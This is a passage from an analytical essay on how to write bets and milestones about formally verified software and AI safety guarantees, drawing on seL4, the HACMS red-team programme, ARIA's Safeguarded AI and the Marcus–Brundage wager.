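Both sides need to know what people have already achieved before they can give sensible probabilities for a threshold. The usual starting point is seL4, which has 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. In 2009, seL4's developers reported that about 9 of the 20 person-years of verification work went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, and 11 into the kernel's own proof. Published accounts of CompCert, the verified C compiler, usually put it at about 100,000 lines of Coq, including the compiler itself, and six person-years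 of work.

Project Everest, a research programme led by Microsoft Research and Inria, set out to verify the software behind secure web connections. One of its early products was HACL\*, a cryptographic library with about 7,000 lines of C, which the researchers generated from about 23,000 lines of code and proof in a language called F\*. That is about three lines of F\* for each line of C, compared with 23 lines of proof for each line of seL4. Cryptographic routines mostly transform numbers and already had precise specifications, whereas a kernel has to manage memory and competing programs. A threshold of 10,000 lines therefore represents very different amounts of work depending on the kind of program.

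Baselines can still correct a careless guess. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a joint attempt with Math, Inc. to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux kernel code that two computers running WireGuard, a program for private connections, use to agree on keys. At seL4's rate this would take nearly three person-years, or about one and a half excluding the work of building reusable tools. If a team finished it in a month, the speed would clearly be new, even though 1,200 lines was already a small amount of code to verify in 2009.

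Benchmarks provide a second kind of baseline. *A benchmark for vericoding* reported in September 2025 that AI models could write verified code for 82% of its Dafny tasks, 44% of its Rust tasks and 27% of its Lean tasks. The tasks differed between languages, so these figures do not show that Lean is three times as hard as Dafny. A bettor also has to specify whether to count the best model's score or every task that any model solves. On one set of tasks in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust, the best model solved 30.7%, but 46.8% were solved by at least one model. A 40% threshold would have been missed on the first measure and met on the second.

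*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) tracks results on an older benchmark, DafnyBench, in which a model has to restore the hints that the Dafny verifier needs to accept a program. The best result rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% with newer models, and to about 96% for all the models combined. DafnyBench does not test whether a model can repair a specification or work within a large codebase, and newer tests such as *Vero* are more demanding.

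For neural networks, the best-known baseline is VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. Its 2022 benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. VGG-16 is far larger than the tiny transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, but the two tasks are hardly comparable. The competing tools check whether small changes to particular images can change the classifier's answer, while Gross and colleagues bounded a network's accuracy over all its inputs. If a milestone specified only the number of parameters, someone could meet it by proving an easy property of a very large network.

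### A measure of scale that is hard to inflate

Lines of proof are the easiest measure to inflate. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on 22 October, describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, but *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines of Rocq for the same project.

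The two writers may be counting different things, but a judge could not settle a bet with figures that differ more than fivefold. Even the lower figure is about 1.5 million lines per library, seven times the length of the seL4 proof. That does not make the libraries seven times as well verified as seL4, whose proof covers everything the kernel does. AI systems can easily write long proofs, and a proof of the same result in a tenth of the lines would count for less.

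Lines of verified code are a somewhat better measure, though a team that writes its own program can make it longer or choose an easier design, as the agent in *Vero* did. Person-years measure human labor, which used to be a fair guide to difficulty but is becoming less reliable as people use AI. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a formal-methods specialist reports verifying a system from its application down to a chip design in five weeks, working alone with consumer AI subscriptions. The specialist does not claim that others could do the same, but even if nobody can, five weeks of one expert's time is a poor measure of the system's size.

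The size of an existing program is the hardest measure to inflate, provided that other people wrote the program, many people use it, and the team may not change it. The parties name the program and version, and agree on the property as the previous section described. The WireGuard project has the right form, because its 1,200 lines are already in the Linux kernel and the proof has to show that they follow the protocol's specification and are memory safe. A bet could go further by drawing the program at random from a list after the deadline, so that nobody could prepare for an easy one.

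For physical systems, an equivalent measure is what the attackers are allowed to do and for how long. Writing more proof does not let a designer shorten a month of attacks by named experts. The number of parts in the lock would be a poor measure, since a designer could add parts that do nothing.

### RAND's survey of experts

Someone setting a threshold for AI infrastructure could start by asking specialists. RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 23 formal-methods experts for a June 2026 report on which parts of that infrastructure can be verified. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the report aimed to determine whether formal methods "could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs".

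A survey like this can help to choose the target. If nearly all the experts agree on whether a component can be verified, a bet on it will probably be too easy or too hard. Components on which they split are better candidates, though formal-methods experts may disagree about a component for reasons unrelated to the dispute between proponents and skeptics.

The share of experts who call something feasible does not measure the probability that it will happen. Suppose each of the 23 experts thinks there is a 60% chance that a team could verify a component within five years. If RAND asked whether this was more likely than not, all 23 would say yes, but the forecast would still be 60%. The chance that a team will actually do it could be much lower if nobody plans to pay for the work. Turning a judgment about feasibility into a forecast requires a date, a budget and a probability.

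The sample is also small. If RAND had drawn its 23 experts at random and half had answered yes, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. Experts in formal methods are not a random sample of people with relevant knowledge. They know the tools best, but may have less experience of running a data centre, and people who have spent a career on a method tend to think it is useful.

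Once projects produce results, they are a better guide than opinions. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded the WireGuard attempt, which Galois calls a stress test with a "win-win outcome". That is a reasonable way to run research, but bettors would have to decide which outcome counts as a loss and replace the project's "compressed timeline" with a specific date.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes another candidate, Keystone. With funding from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL want to build software that serves language models to users and has machine-checked guarantees. One danger is that queries from different customers may not be properly isolated when they share a graphics processor. Both sides might expect a proof that the software keeps the queries apart. They would be more likely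 to disagree about whether to expect a proof that no customer can learn anything about another's queries by timing the processor, because that proof needs an accurate model of the hardware.

### When the threshold goes out of date

AI proof writing may make any scale the parties choose obsolete before the deadline. In December 2025, the month of Kleppmann's prediction, a bettor might have thought it bold to predict that AI would prove security properties for ten widely used libraries by the end of 2027. Anthropic announced 123 of them in October 2026, fourteen months early.

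Suppose proponents initially gave the ten libraries a 50% chance and skeptics gave them 10%, so the expected information was about 0.15 bits. If AI tools then improve rapidly and the estimates rise to 97% and 92%, the expected information falls to about 0.009 bits. The bet still pays the proponent, and she may have earned the money by foreseeing the improvement. But an observer who has watched the tools improve will learn almost nothing more about guarantees from the result.

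Costs have fallen just as fast. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool completed a project to verify the messaging app Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had previously taken three specialists five months. If a bet on Tegmark's promise to verify Signal had accepted a proof of the protocol as enough, winning it would now cost less than many people would stake on it.

However, a threshold that counts theorems or verified libraries will go out of date sooner than one that counts kinds of attack or months of survival. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. Their company sells verification work, so they have an interest in saying this, but it fits the earlier evidence that AI writes proofs better than it writes specifications.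 The parties should therefore put as much of the difficulty as they can into the kinds of attack and the months of survival.

### Staggered thresholds

One remedy is to bet on several thresholds at once. The parties could use all three locks from the beginning of this section as successive thresholds and settle each one separately.

If the original probabilities are right, knowing how far up the ladder the engineers got provides about 0.164 bits, almost exactly as much as knowing only whether they reached the middle step, the keyhole lock. The other steps add so little because the two sides disagree mainly about the middle one. For instance, if the engineers reach it, the proponent gives them a 5/60 (8%) chance of also reaching the top, and the skeptic gives them a 1/15 (7%) chance.

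The ladder helps keep the bet informative if both sides' estimates shift. Suppose that a year into the bet, better tools lead the two sides to raise their estimates to 95% and 90% for the keyhole lock, and to 60% and 15% for the laboratory lock. A bet on the keyhole lock alone would then provide only about 0.007 bits of evidence, while the ladder would still provide about 0.16 bits, mostly from its top step. If the project turns out to be harder than everyone thought, the lower steps provide the same protection.

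The steps have to be far apart so that they don't all become outdated at once. Steps of 10, 12 and 15 verified libraries would all have become outdated in October 2026. Bettors on software might instead choose 10, 1,000 and 100,000 libraries. A step can also change in kind, for example from a proof about one library to a proof about a whole operating system.

### Cost ceilings

Another remedy is to limit what the team may spend. Proponents claim that AI will make verification routine, and a single success after enormous effort would not show that. If the target and the budget are both fixed, meeting the milestone shows that the work has become at least that cheap. A ceiling of $10,000 for verifying the WireGuard handshake would be a demanding test if specialists currently need more than a year.

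The condition must specify which costs count. The ceiling should cover every attempt, including the failures, which OpenAI's figure of less than $2,000 per mathematical problem left out. It should also include the cost of people's time. The specialist in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* used only consumer subscriptions, but five weeks of an expert's labour costs far more. The paper fixed its accounting method in advance, which is a good precedent for a wager. The cost of writing the specification should count too, since a team could otherwise have experts spend six months on it and then report that the proof cost $500.

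A cost ceiling also becomes easier to meet as prices fall, so it only delays the problem. And it cannot make a poor milestone distinguish between the two sides' views. If both sides expect AI to verify a program eventually, they may also roughly agree on the cost. Cost matters more for the physical claims, because Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model at a reasonable price.

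### How long to wait

The simplest remedy is an early deadline, which leaves less time for the tools to change. But it also gives the engineers less time, so a missed deadline may show only that nobody can build a lock in six months.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the proponent thinks there is a 30% chance each year that someone will build the lock if nobody has yet, and the skeptic thinks the chance is 5%. The proponent then puts the probability of success within *t* years at 1 − 0.7^*t*, and the skeptic puts it at 1 − 0.95^*t*. The table shows what an undecided observer could learn from different deadlines.

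| Years allowed | Proponent | Skeptic | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 0.09 bits |
| 3 | 66% | 14% | 0.21 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 23% | 0.29 bits |
| 10 | 97% | 40% | 0.32 bits |
| 20 | 99.9% | 64% | 0.20 bits |

A deadline can be too late as well as too early. Even the skeptic expects a lock within twenty years, so success by then is weaker evidence than success within five. The three-year bet provides about two-thirds as much information as the ten-year bet, but seven years sooner. That makes it the better choice for people who have to decide in the next few years whether to rely on formal guarantees.

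The calculation assumes that the yearly chances stay the same. If AI tools raise both over time, the two sides' probabilities will climb faster and the most informative deadline will come earlier. This is another reason to prefer early deadlines for milestones that depend mostly on proofs.

Physical milestones cannot be sped up in the same way. An AI system may finish a proof in an afternoon, but someone still has to make the lock, and a month-long test of attacks on it cannot be shortened. It therefore makes sense to set one date for building the object and a later one for testing it, as the 2024 bet does. On the illustrative figures above, a proponent would have given the designers about a 50% chance of succeeding in the roughly two years the bet allowed them, and a skeptic about 10%, provided that somebody started work.

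## Making sure the demonstration is attempted

A bet on a lock does not oblige anyone to build one. Goldhaber expected to see relevant work soon after betting, but that work did not begin. Such milestones probably fail most often because nobody tries to meet them, and an observer learns very little when that happens.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a serious team will attempt a lock before the deadline. An attempt has a 60% chance of succeeding if the proponents are right about formal guarantees, and a 5% chance if they are wrong. The overall chance of a lock is then 6% if they are right and 0.5% if they are wrong. A lock would therefore be 12 times as likely if they are right, and seeing one would raise an undecided observer's confidence in them from 50% to 92%. But there will be no lock 94% of the time if they are right and 99.5% of the time if they are wrong. A miss therefore has a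 likelihood ratio of about 0.94 and lowers the observer's confidence only to 49%.

If the observer knows that a serious team tried and failed, the ratio is 40/95, or about 0.42, and their confidence falls to 30%. The ratio for success is 12 whatever the chance of an attempt, because that chance multiplies both probabilities and cancels out. The table shows what an observer learns if they find out only whether a lock exists.

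| Chance of an attempt | Likelihood ratio of a miss | Confidence after a miss | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 49% | 0.02 bits |
| 50% | 0.72 | 42% | 0.12 bits |
| 90% | 0.48 | 33% | 0.24 bits |
| 100% | 0.42 | 30% | 0.28 bits |

Making the attempt certain multiplies the expected information by about 14. Few changes to the wording of a resolution condition could do as much.

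### What it means if nobody tries

A skeptic can reply that the lack of an attempt is itself evidence, because somebody should want to demonstrate a guarantee if guarantees are as close and as valuable as proponents believe. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 30% if proponents are right about how close guarantees are, and 10% if they are wrong. If nobody tries, the likelihood ratio is 70/90, or 0.78, which lowers an undecided observer's confidence that they are right from 50% to 44%.

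This is a good argument about whether guarantees will arrive in time, because a safeguard that nobody funds will not protect anyone, whatever the reason for the lack of funding. It does not bear on whether guarantees are possible.

Even on timing, the strength of the evidence depends on whether anyone had a reason to fund this demonstration. A verified lock has few obvious customers. If funders would ignore it whether or not the proponents are right, their lack of interest has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. Goldhaber's mistaken forecast is a little more informative, and an observer can reasonably count it against his sense of timing.

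### Betting only if somebody tries

Under a conditional wager of the kind Hatfield-Dodds was willing to discuss, both parties take their money back if nobody registers an attempt by the deadline.

The condition changes which odds a proponent can accept. Goldhaber needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even. On the illustrative figures above, his chance would be only 6%, so he should decline the bet even though he thinks an attempt would probably succeed. If the bet counts only after an attempt, his chance is 60% and he could accept even money.

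The condition by itself produces little evidence. If observers learn whether anyone tried, as well as whether anyone succeeded, the expected information rises only from 0.020 to 0.028 bits, because nine times out of ten there is still no attempt to learn from. The parties can make better use of those cases by placing a second bet on whether anyone will register. The second bet would be about effort and timing and the first about feasibility, so a skeptic who expects no attempt could win the second without claiming to have won the first.

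The parties also have to decide what counts as an attempt. If a student registers a summer project, proponents might give it a 5% chance of success and skeptics 1%. Its failure would be only weak evidence against the proponents' view, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.96 (95% to 99%), but the proponent would lose the whole stake. Requiring a minimum budget, or a team that both parties accept, would prevent this.

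Late registration causes the opposite problem. A team could work for a year and register only when its lock was nearly finished. By then, proponents might give success a 95% probability and skeptics 50%, so success would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. The team should therefore register before it starts work.

### Prizes

A prize can make an attempt more likely, but only if it is large enough. Suppose designing and building the lock costs $500,000. A team that gives itself a 60% chance of success needs a prize of at least $833,000 to break even, and a team that gives itself a 5% chance needs $10 million. A prize of $1 million would therefore attract only people who agree with the proponents. If nobody entered, that would be some evidence that few capable engineers are so optimistic, though it might also mean that the optimistic ones could not raise the money to start.

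Competition makes prizes less attractive. If two equally good teams enter and split the prize when both succeed, each wins 42% of it on average, and the break-even prize rises to about $1.2 million. A $1 million prize would then be worth entering for only one team, which a funder could have hired for $500,000.

A skeptic may still prefer to offer a prize, because they pay only if somebody succeeds. Someone who gives the single team a 5% chance of success expects to pay, on average, only $50,000 of the $1 million. Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000 stake was a fair test of his confidence, but it would hardly persuade anyone to spend a year designing a lock.

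Prizes are better suited to recruiting attackers, whose work costs less. Attackers matter because a lock's survival is also uninformative if nobody tries to break it. Suppose a serious attack would open a flawed lock 80% of the time and never open a sound one. A sound lock is then five times as likely as a flawed one to survive a serious attack. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone serious will attack, a sound lock is just 1/0.92, or about 1.09, times as likely to survive, and an observer should barely change their mind after seeing a lock survive.

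### HACMS, a demonstration with paid attackers

A funder can instead pay for both attempts. DARPA, the American defence research agency, did this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It hired engineers to rebuild the software of several vehicles using formal methods, and a separate *red team* to break into them. Draper Laboratory led the red team under a contract that ran from 2012 to 2017.

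*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the red team began with six weeks of access to the original vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The team connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, the engineers' own account by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, adds that within an hour the red team compromised Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

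The engineers then had three phases of 18 months, and had to hand over working vehicles at the end of each. By the end of the first, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of new high-assurance code and almost all its original functions. The engineers had proved three main properties:

- The software is memory safe, which rules out buffer overflows and similar errors.
- The quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
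- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects its motors.

In the second phase, they added the seL4 kernel to the computer that communicates with the ground. The kernel kept the critical software apart from an unverified camera program running on Linux. This let the red team try a harsher test, starting with full administrator control of the Linux part.

| Vehicle | What the attackers had | What happened |
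|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter and helicopter | Documents and source code | They took over the quadcopter and compromised the helicopter |
| Quadcopter after phase 1 | Documents and source code, for six weeks | They could not break in by radio |
| Quadcopter and helicopter after phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the Linux part | They could destroy the camera program but not get out of the Linux part or disturb the flight |
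| Helicopter in the phase 3 demonstration | Malware on a maintenance device or in the camera software | Both attacks failed |

The red team's failures are meaningful evidence because the same people had already broken into the original vehicles. Without that first test, a skeptic could have blamed the failures on the team's lack of skill. A bet on a lock could copy this by asking the experts to open several ordinary high-security locks before they try the verified one.

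The engineers had left much outside the proofs. They assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle. According to Cofer and colleagues, they also accepted that anyone can jam a radio link, and that the vehicle must obey an authorised user even if the command would crash it. The helicopter's flight-control computer, which sat behind the computer running seL4, used an unverified commercial operating system. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified.

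Cofer and colleagues write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. The red team's own final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the engineers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but says that vulnerabilities remained. One aircraft could cross its *geofence*, the boundary it was supposed to stay inside, and the red team could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the engineers had poorly modeled how quickly it could slow down. Draper Laboratory classes both as weaknesses in the specification. It also found weaknesses in the communications, much of which DARPA had ruled out of scope, and warned that non-experts could misuse the tools and believe they had guarantees they did not have.

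The outcome of a wager on HACMS would therefore have depended on the claim it tested. "Attackers with the source code cannot take over the quadcopter by radio in six weeks" would have been met. "The vehicles stay inside their geofences and avoid obstacles" would have been missed because the model of braking was wrong, which is the kind of problem skeptics of world models usually raise. DARPA's result is good evidence for verified software, but it is also a reason for caution about the harder claim that proofs can guarantee behavior in the physical world.

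Bettors would have to change two features of the arrangement. First, the red team reported what it found after each phase so that the engineers could fix it. Bettors would have to specify which round counts. Second, some of the vulnerabilities in the first assessment were declared out of scope only after the red team had found them. In a wager, both sides should agree on the exclusions before the attack.

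### The targets of Safeguarded AI

The British agency ARIA made the most prominent public commitment to demonstrating the physical claim. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, then led by Dalrymple, set out to build a *gatekeeper*, an AI-assisted system that would check a proof about the real-world consequences of another AI system's behaviour before allowing that system to act.

ARIA's 2024 thesis divided the work into three areas, each aimed at a claim that skeptics make. Skeptics say that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, so ARIA planned to build a tool that let experts in fields such as power grids or epidemics write models and specifications without being mathematicians. They say that provably safe AI would be uncompetitive, so ARIA planned to train a controller for a complex system, in simulation, with proven bounds on its probability of failure. The controller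 had to perform better and cope better with adverse events than controllers without such bounds. Skeptics also say that nobody would use such systems, so ARIA planned to get an organisation to maintain one in production.

ARIA also wanted the programme to end with a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Its greatest hope was a global scientific consensus that would let countries agree to use frontier AI only with quantitative guarantees. In August 2024, ARIA added ideas for international cooperation, including joint workshops and shared funding.

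The attempt had begun by April 2025, when University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine British teams were working on the applications area. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, Dalrymple explained why the programme then changed course. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities that ARIA had planned to pay a specialist machine-learning team to develop. After he told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop the selection at once, and they stopped it.

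His leading idea for a new demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. He cited HACMS as evidence that this could work. Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

In 2026, ARIA also dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems, although the existing projects would run to completion. ARIA had wanted to show that people could access AI in a much safer form than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that developers might not make risky AI openly available, and ARIA said events had proved that assumption false.

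Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the changes in full in the new thesis of May 2026. ARIA had moved £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, from machine learning to the mathematical toolkit. ARIA now considered a timely international consensus on gatekeepers "less likely" and would try to make society more resilient instead. Applications would start with cybersecurity and move towards physical systems as the tools improved. The programme would end in late 2027, and until then it would keep "regularly recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier".

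These are respectable reasons for moving public money, and they bear on different parts of the dispute. Faster progress in AI supports proponents' claims about proof-writing. The open release of risky AI supports the skeptics who expected the economy to adopt mainstream AI regardless. ARIA did not report that its teams had tried and failed to build adequate world models, so the change of plan is weak evidence about whether such models are feasible. It is stronger evidence about timing, because the programme best placed to demonstrate guarantees for physical systems decided that other work was more urgent.

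### Which of the 2024 targets a judge could still score

Changing a plan does not prevent a judge from scoring the original one. The table takes the end of 2027 as the deadline.

| Target in 2024 | What has happened since | Can a judge score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who are not mathematicians use a tool to write models and specifications | ARIA increased the funding for tools | Yes, by giving the tool to such experts and checking what they write |
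| A controller with proven bounds beats uncertified ones in simulation | ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work, though it still wants tools for proofs about neural controllers | Yes, once someone names the system and the rival controllers |
| An organisation keeps a gatekeeper-protected system in production, in a physical setting | ARIA dropped the second call; earlier projects continue | Yes, but the judge needs a minimum period of use |
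| A proof of concept beats existing operations in a domain worth billions | ARIA still names grids, supply chains and clinical trials, but a software demonstration would now satisfy its stated goal | Yes, if the parties agree who estimates the value |
| A scientific consensus forms behind guarantees | ARIA thinks a timely international consensus is less likely | No, because ARIA never specified who had to agree |

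The first target is the most useful to score because the attempt is still under way and has more money than before. Failure to meet the controller or production system target would mostly reflect the cancelled funding, but success on either would still be impressive. A project led by the start-up HASH could surprise people. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. According to ARIA, the team is now working with industrial partners on tools they could use.

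Anyone who had bet on the 2024 targets would have wanted a clause covering cancelled funding. Someone outside both camps should control the event that voids a wager. Voiding the bet if ARIA withdraws its support seems fair unless the proponent works for ARIA, since he could then cancel a project to escape a losing bet.

### Betting on a target that keeps moving

ARIA's cybersecurity projects use much the same arrangement as HACMS, at a faster pace. In its May 2026 call, ARIA offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams" to build and verify software and one independent red team to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams build for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and in the last week each blue team reviews the results and chooses its next target with ARIA. By November 2026, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting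 code on Android devices.

A bet on what the projects will have achieved by the end of 2027 would be hard to write, because nobody yet knows what the later targets will be. A bet on a single cycle is much easier, because each blue team has to declare a specification and a threat model, and the parties can bet after the declaration and before the attack. At that point, both attempts are almost certain to take place. About eight cycles fit between September 2026 and November 2027, so several teams could produce dozens of results.

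The red team has only one week to attack, compared with six in HACMS, although it can watch the development throughout. The choice of targets is a larger weakness. The call excludes social engineering, misconfiguration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels from the claim being tested, and most people on both sides expect verified software to survive the remaining attacks. ARIA has therefore made attempts nearly certain for claims on which the two sides mostly agree, but less likely for the physical claims on which they disagree.

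A physical demonstration need not cost much more. ARIA budgeted about £2.5–3.5 million for each blue team and £2–3 million for the red team. At those prices, funding one team to build a verified lock and another to attack it would cost £4.5–6.5 million, or about a tenth of the programme's budget. ARIA has said it may open another call for applications in 2027, but a team that started then would have less than a year before the programme ends.

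## Choosing odds, stakes and a judge

The stakes Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds put on the lock are useful mainly as evidence of what the two men believed, but they are weaker evidence than one might expect.

### What the odds reveal

Someone who risks $1,000 to win $10,000 breaks even if the chance of winning is 1,000/11,000, or about 9.1%. If the two men cared only about the money, Goldhaber thought his chance of winning was at least that high, and Hatfield-Dodds thought it was at most that high. The odds don't show how far apart their estimates were. Goldhaber might have put it at 70% and Hatfield-Dodds at 1%, or they might have put it at 10% and 8%.

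Goldhaber's later estimate of "below 10%" was close to the break-even point for his side of the bet. At 10%, he would still gain $100 on average, but at 8% he would lose $120 on average.

Bettors reveal more if they also publish their probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, disagreed about how likely it was that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* gives Yudkowsky's estimate as above 16% and Christiano's as below 8%. Any odds between those figures would suit both. At 12%, for example, Yudkowsky would put $12 into a $100 pot and Christiano $88, and each would expect to gain more than $4.

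Yudkowsky's figure depended on the wording, however. When he saw that the challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest, he called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and stood by 16% only for the ability itself.

### Who pays for an unclear result

In the lock bet's neutral outcome, Goldhaber gives $500 to charity and Hatfield-Dodds gives $5,000. Let *g* be the probability that the proponent wins, *z* the probability that the skeptic wins, and *n* the probability of a neutral result. Counting donations as losses, their expected gains are

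proponent: 10,000*g* − 1,000*z* − 500*n*

skeptic: 1,000*z* − 10,000*g* − 5,000*n*

The two add up to −5,500*n*, because that is what the charity receives on average.

Suppose the proponent has a 5% chance of winning and the skeptic 95%. The skeptic then expects to gain $450 and the proponent to lose $450. Now suppose that vague wording lowers the skeptic's chance of winning to 85% and leaves a 10% chance of a neutral result. The proponent now expects to lose $400 (500 − 850 − 50), and the skeptic expects to lose $150 (850 − 500 − 500). On average, the vague wording saves the proponent $50 and costs the skeptic $600.

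The table shows what each side has to believe about *g* before the bet is worth taking.

| Chance of a neutral result | Proponent needs *g* above | Skeptic needs *g* below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| 15% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 8.2% | No value is low enough |

If the chance of a neutral result is more than one in six, the skeptic should refuse the bet even if he is certain that the proponent can't win. Giving half of each stake costs the skeptic ten times as much as the proponent, though it sounds fair. If each side gave $500 instead, the vague wording in the example would cost the skeptic $150.

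A neutral result can also hurt the proponent. If he gets one instead of a win, he is $10,500 worse off and the skeptic is $5,000 better off. This could happen in the lock bet if someone built the lock and no expert made a credible attempt to pick it. So Hatfield-Dodds would do better financially if nobody attacked the lock, unless he thought the experts had at least a 45% chance of picking it. He suggested a public contest himself, so there is no sign he would discourage one. But a bet between less scrupulous people should oblige both sides to help recruit attackers.

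### Other reasons to take a bet

Small stakes are a weak test of belief because people may bet for other reasons. If Goldhaber had thought his chance of winning was only 5%, he would have expected to lose $450, which he might have considered a reasonable price for drawing attention to the project. After agreeing the stakes with Goldhaber in the thread under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Hatfield-Dodds wrote, "I expect to feel pretty good about both the process and the outcome". Raising the stakes reduces this problem, but someone who can't afford to lose $10,000 may turn down odds they think are good.

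A long wait for settlement also distorts the odds. If Hatfield-Dodds had to deposit his $10,000 for three years, he would give up about $1,250 in interest at 4% a year. He could win only $1,000, so he would lose money even if he won the bet. The lock bet's terms don't require a deposit, which avoids this loss but means each man has to trust the other to pay.

People can take or avoid a bet because of its effect on their reputation. In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025. The AI would have to work autonomously, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Mechanize sells training environments for AI, so Besiroglu might gain from the publicity even if he lost. Litt gave him 3:1 odds, which made sense if Litt thought the chance of such papers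 was below 25%. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt wrote that he now expected to lose. Odds set at the start don't reflect later changes of mind like this one, so bettors should agree to publish new estimates at fixed intervals.

A bettor who can influence the result is harder to deal with. Litt also judges whether the papers are good enough, so Besiroglu has to rely on his honesty. Litt openly says he expects to lose, which suggests that Besiroglu chose well, but strangers should not copy the arrangement. Similarly, a research director who bets on her own programme might steer it towards a narrow result that wins the bet. The parties can reduce this risk by requiring outsiders to choose the test cases.

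### The Marcus–Brundage bet

A broader bet about AI shows how charitable stakes and a panel with wide discretion affect the odds. In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI, bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Under the terms they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

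To break even, Brundage needs the probability that AI will succeed to be at least 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus needs only a 9% chance that it will fall short, so he could accept the bet while holding almost any view. Both men therefore warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

They also promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, with the winner choosing where all $22,000 goes. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as one given to his own. He is then risking the equivalent of $4,000 to gain $400, which keeps the odds at 10:1 but makes the effective stakes a fifth of the stated amounts.

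One of the tasks is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check. To pass, an AI has to convert 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. After Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage added a footnote limiting the task to proofs that rely on results in existing formal libraries, or on results that need only a limited amount of further reading. They left the amount of reading to be announced.

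Getting all 20 papers right is demanding. If a system converts each paper correctly with probability *r*, independently of the others, it passes with probability *r*^20. A system that is right 95% of the time would pass only 36% of the time, and it would need to be right about 96.6% of the time to have an even chance of passing.

The other tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert. Three much harder ones require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Even if AI completes the other seven tasks, Brundage needs it to complete at least one of these three. A reader told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal.

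The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* agreed, giving Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025. The bet remains open until the end of 2027. OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 make the discovery task seem less unlikely than it did in early 2025, but the judges would still have to decide whether any of them was "paradigm-shifting".

Marcus and Brundage asked the judges to decide whether each task is *feasible* at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so that the bet would not depend on anybody building a system to do it. Judges can reasonably do this for software, because they can commission a trial within that budget. It would work badly for a lock that nobody has designed, because the judges would have to answer the same question the bettors disagree about.

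### Prediction markets on formal guarantees

A private bet records two people's views on the day they make it, while a prediction market can include many more people and let them update their views every day. On Manifold, users trade on questions with play money, and the price serves as a probability. On Metaculus, forecasters submit probabilities and receive scores for accuracy.

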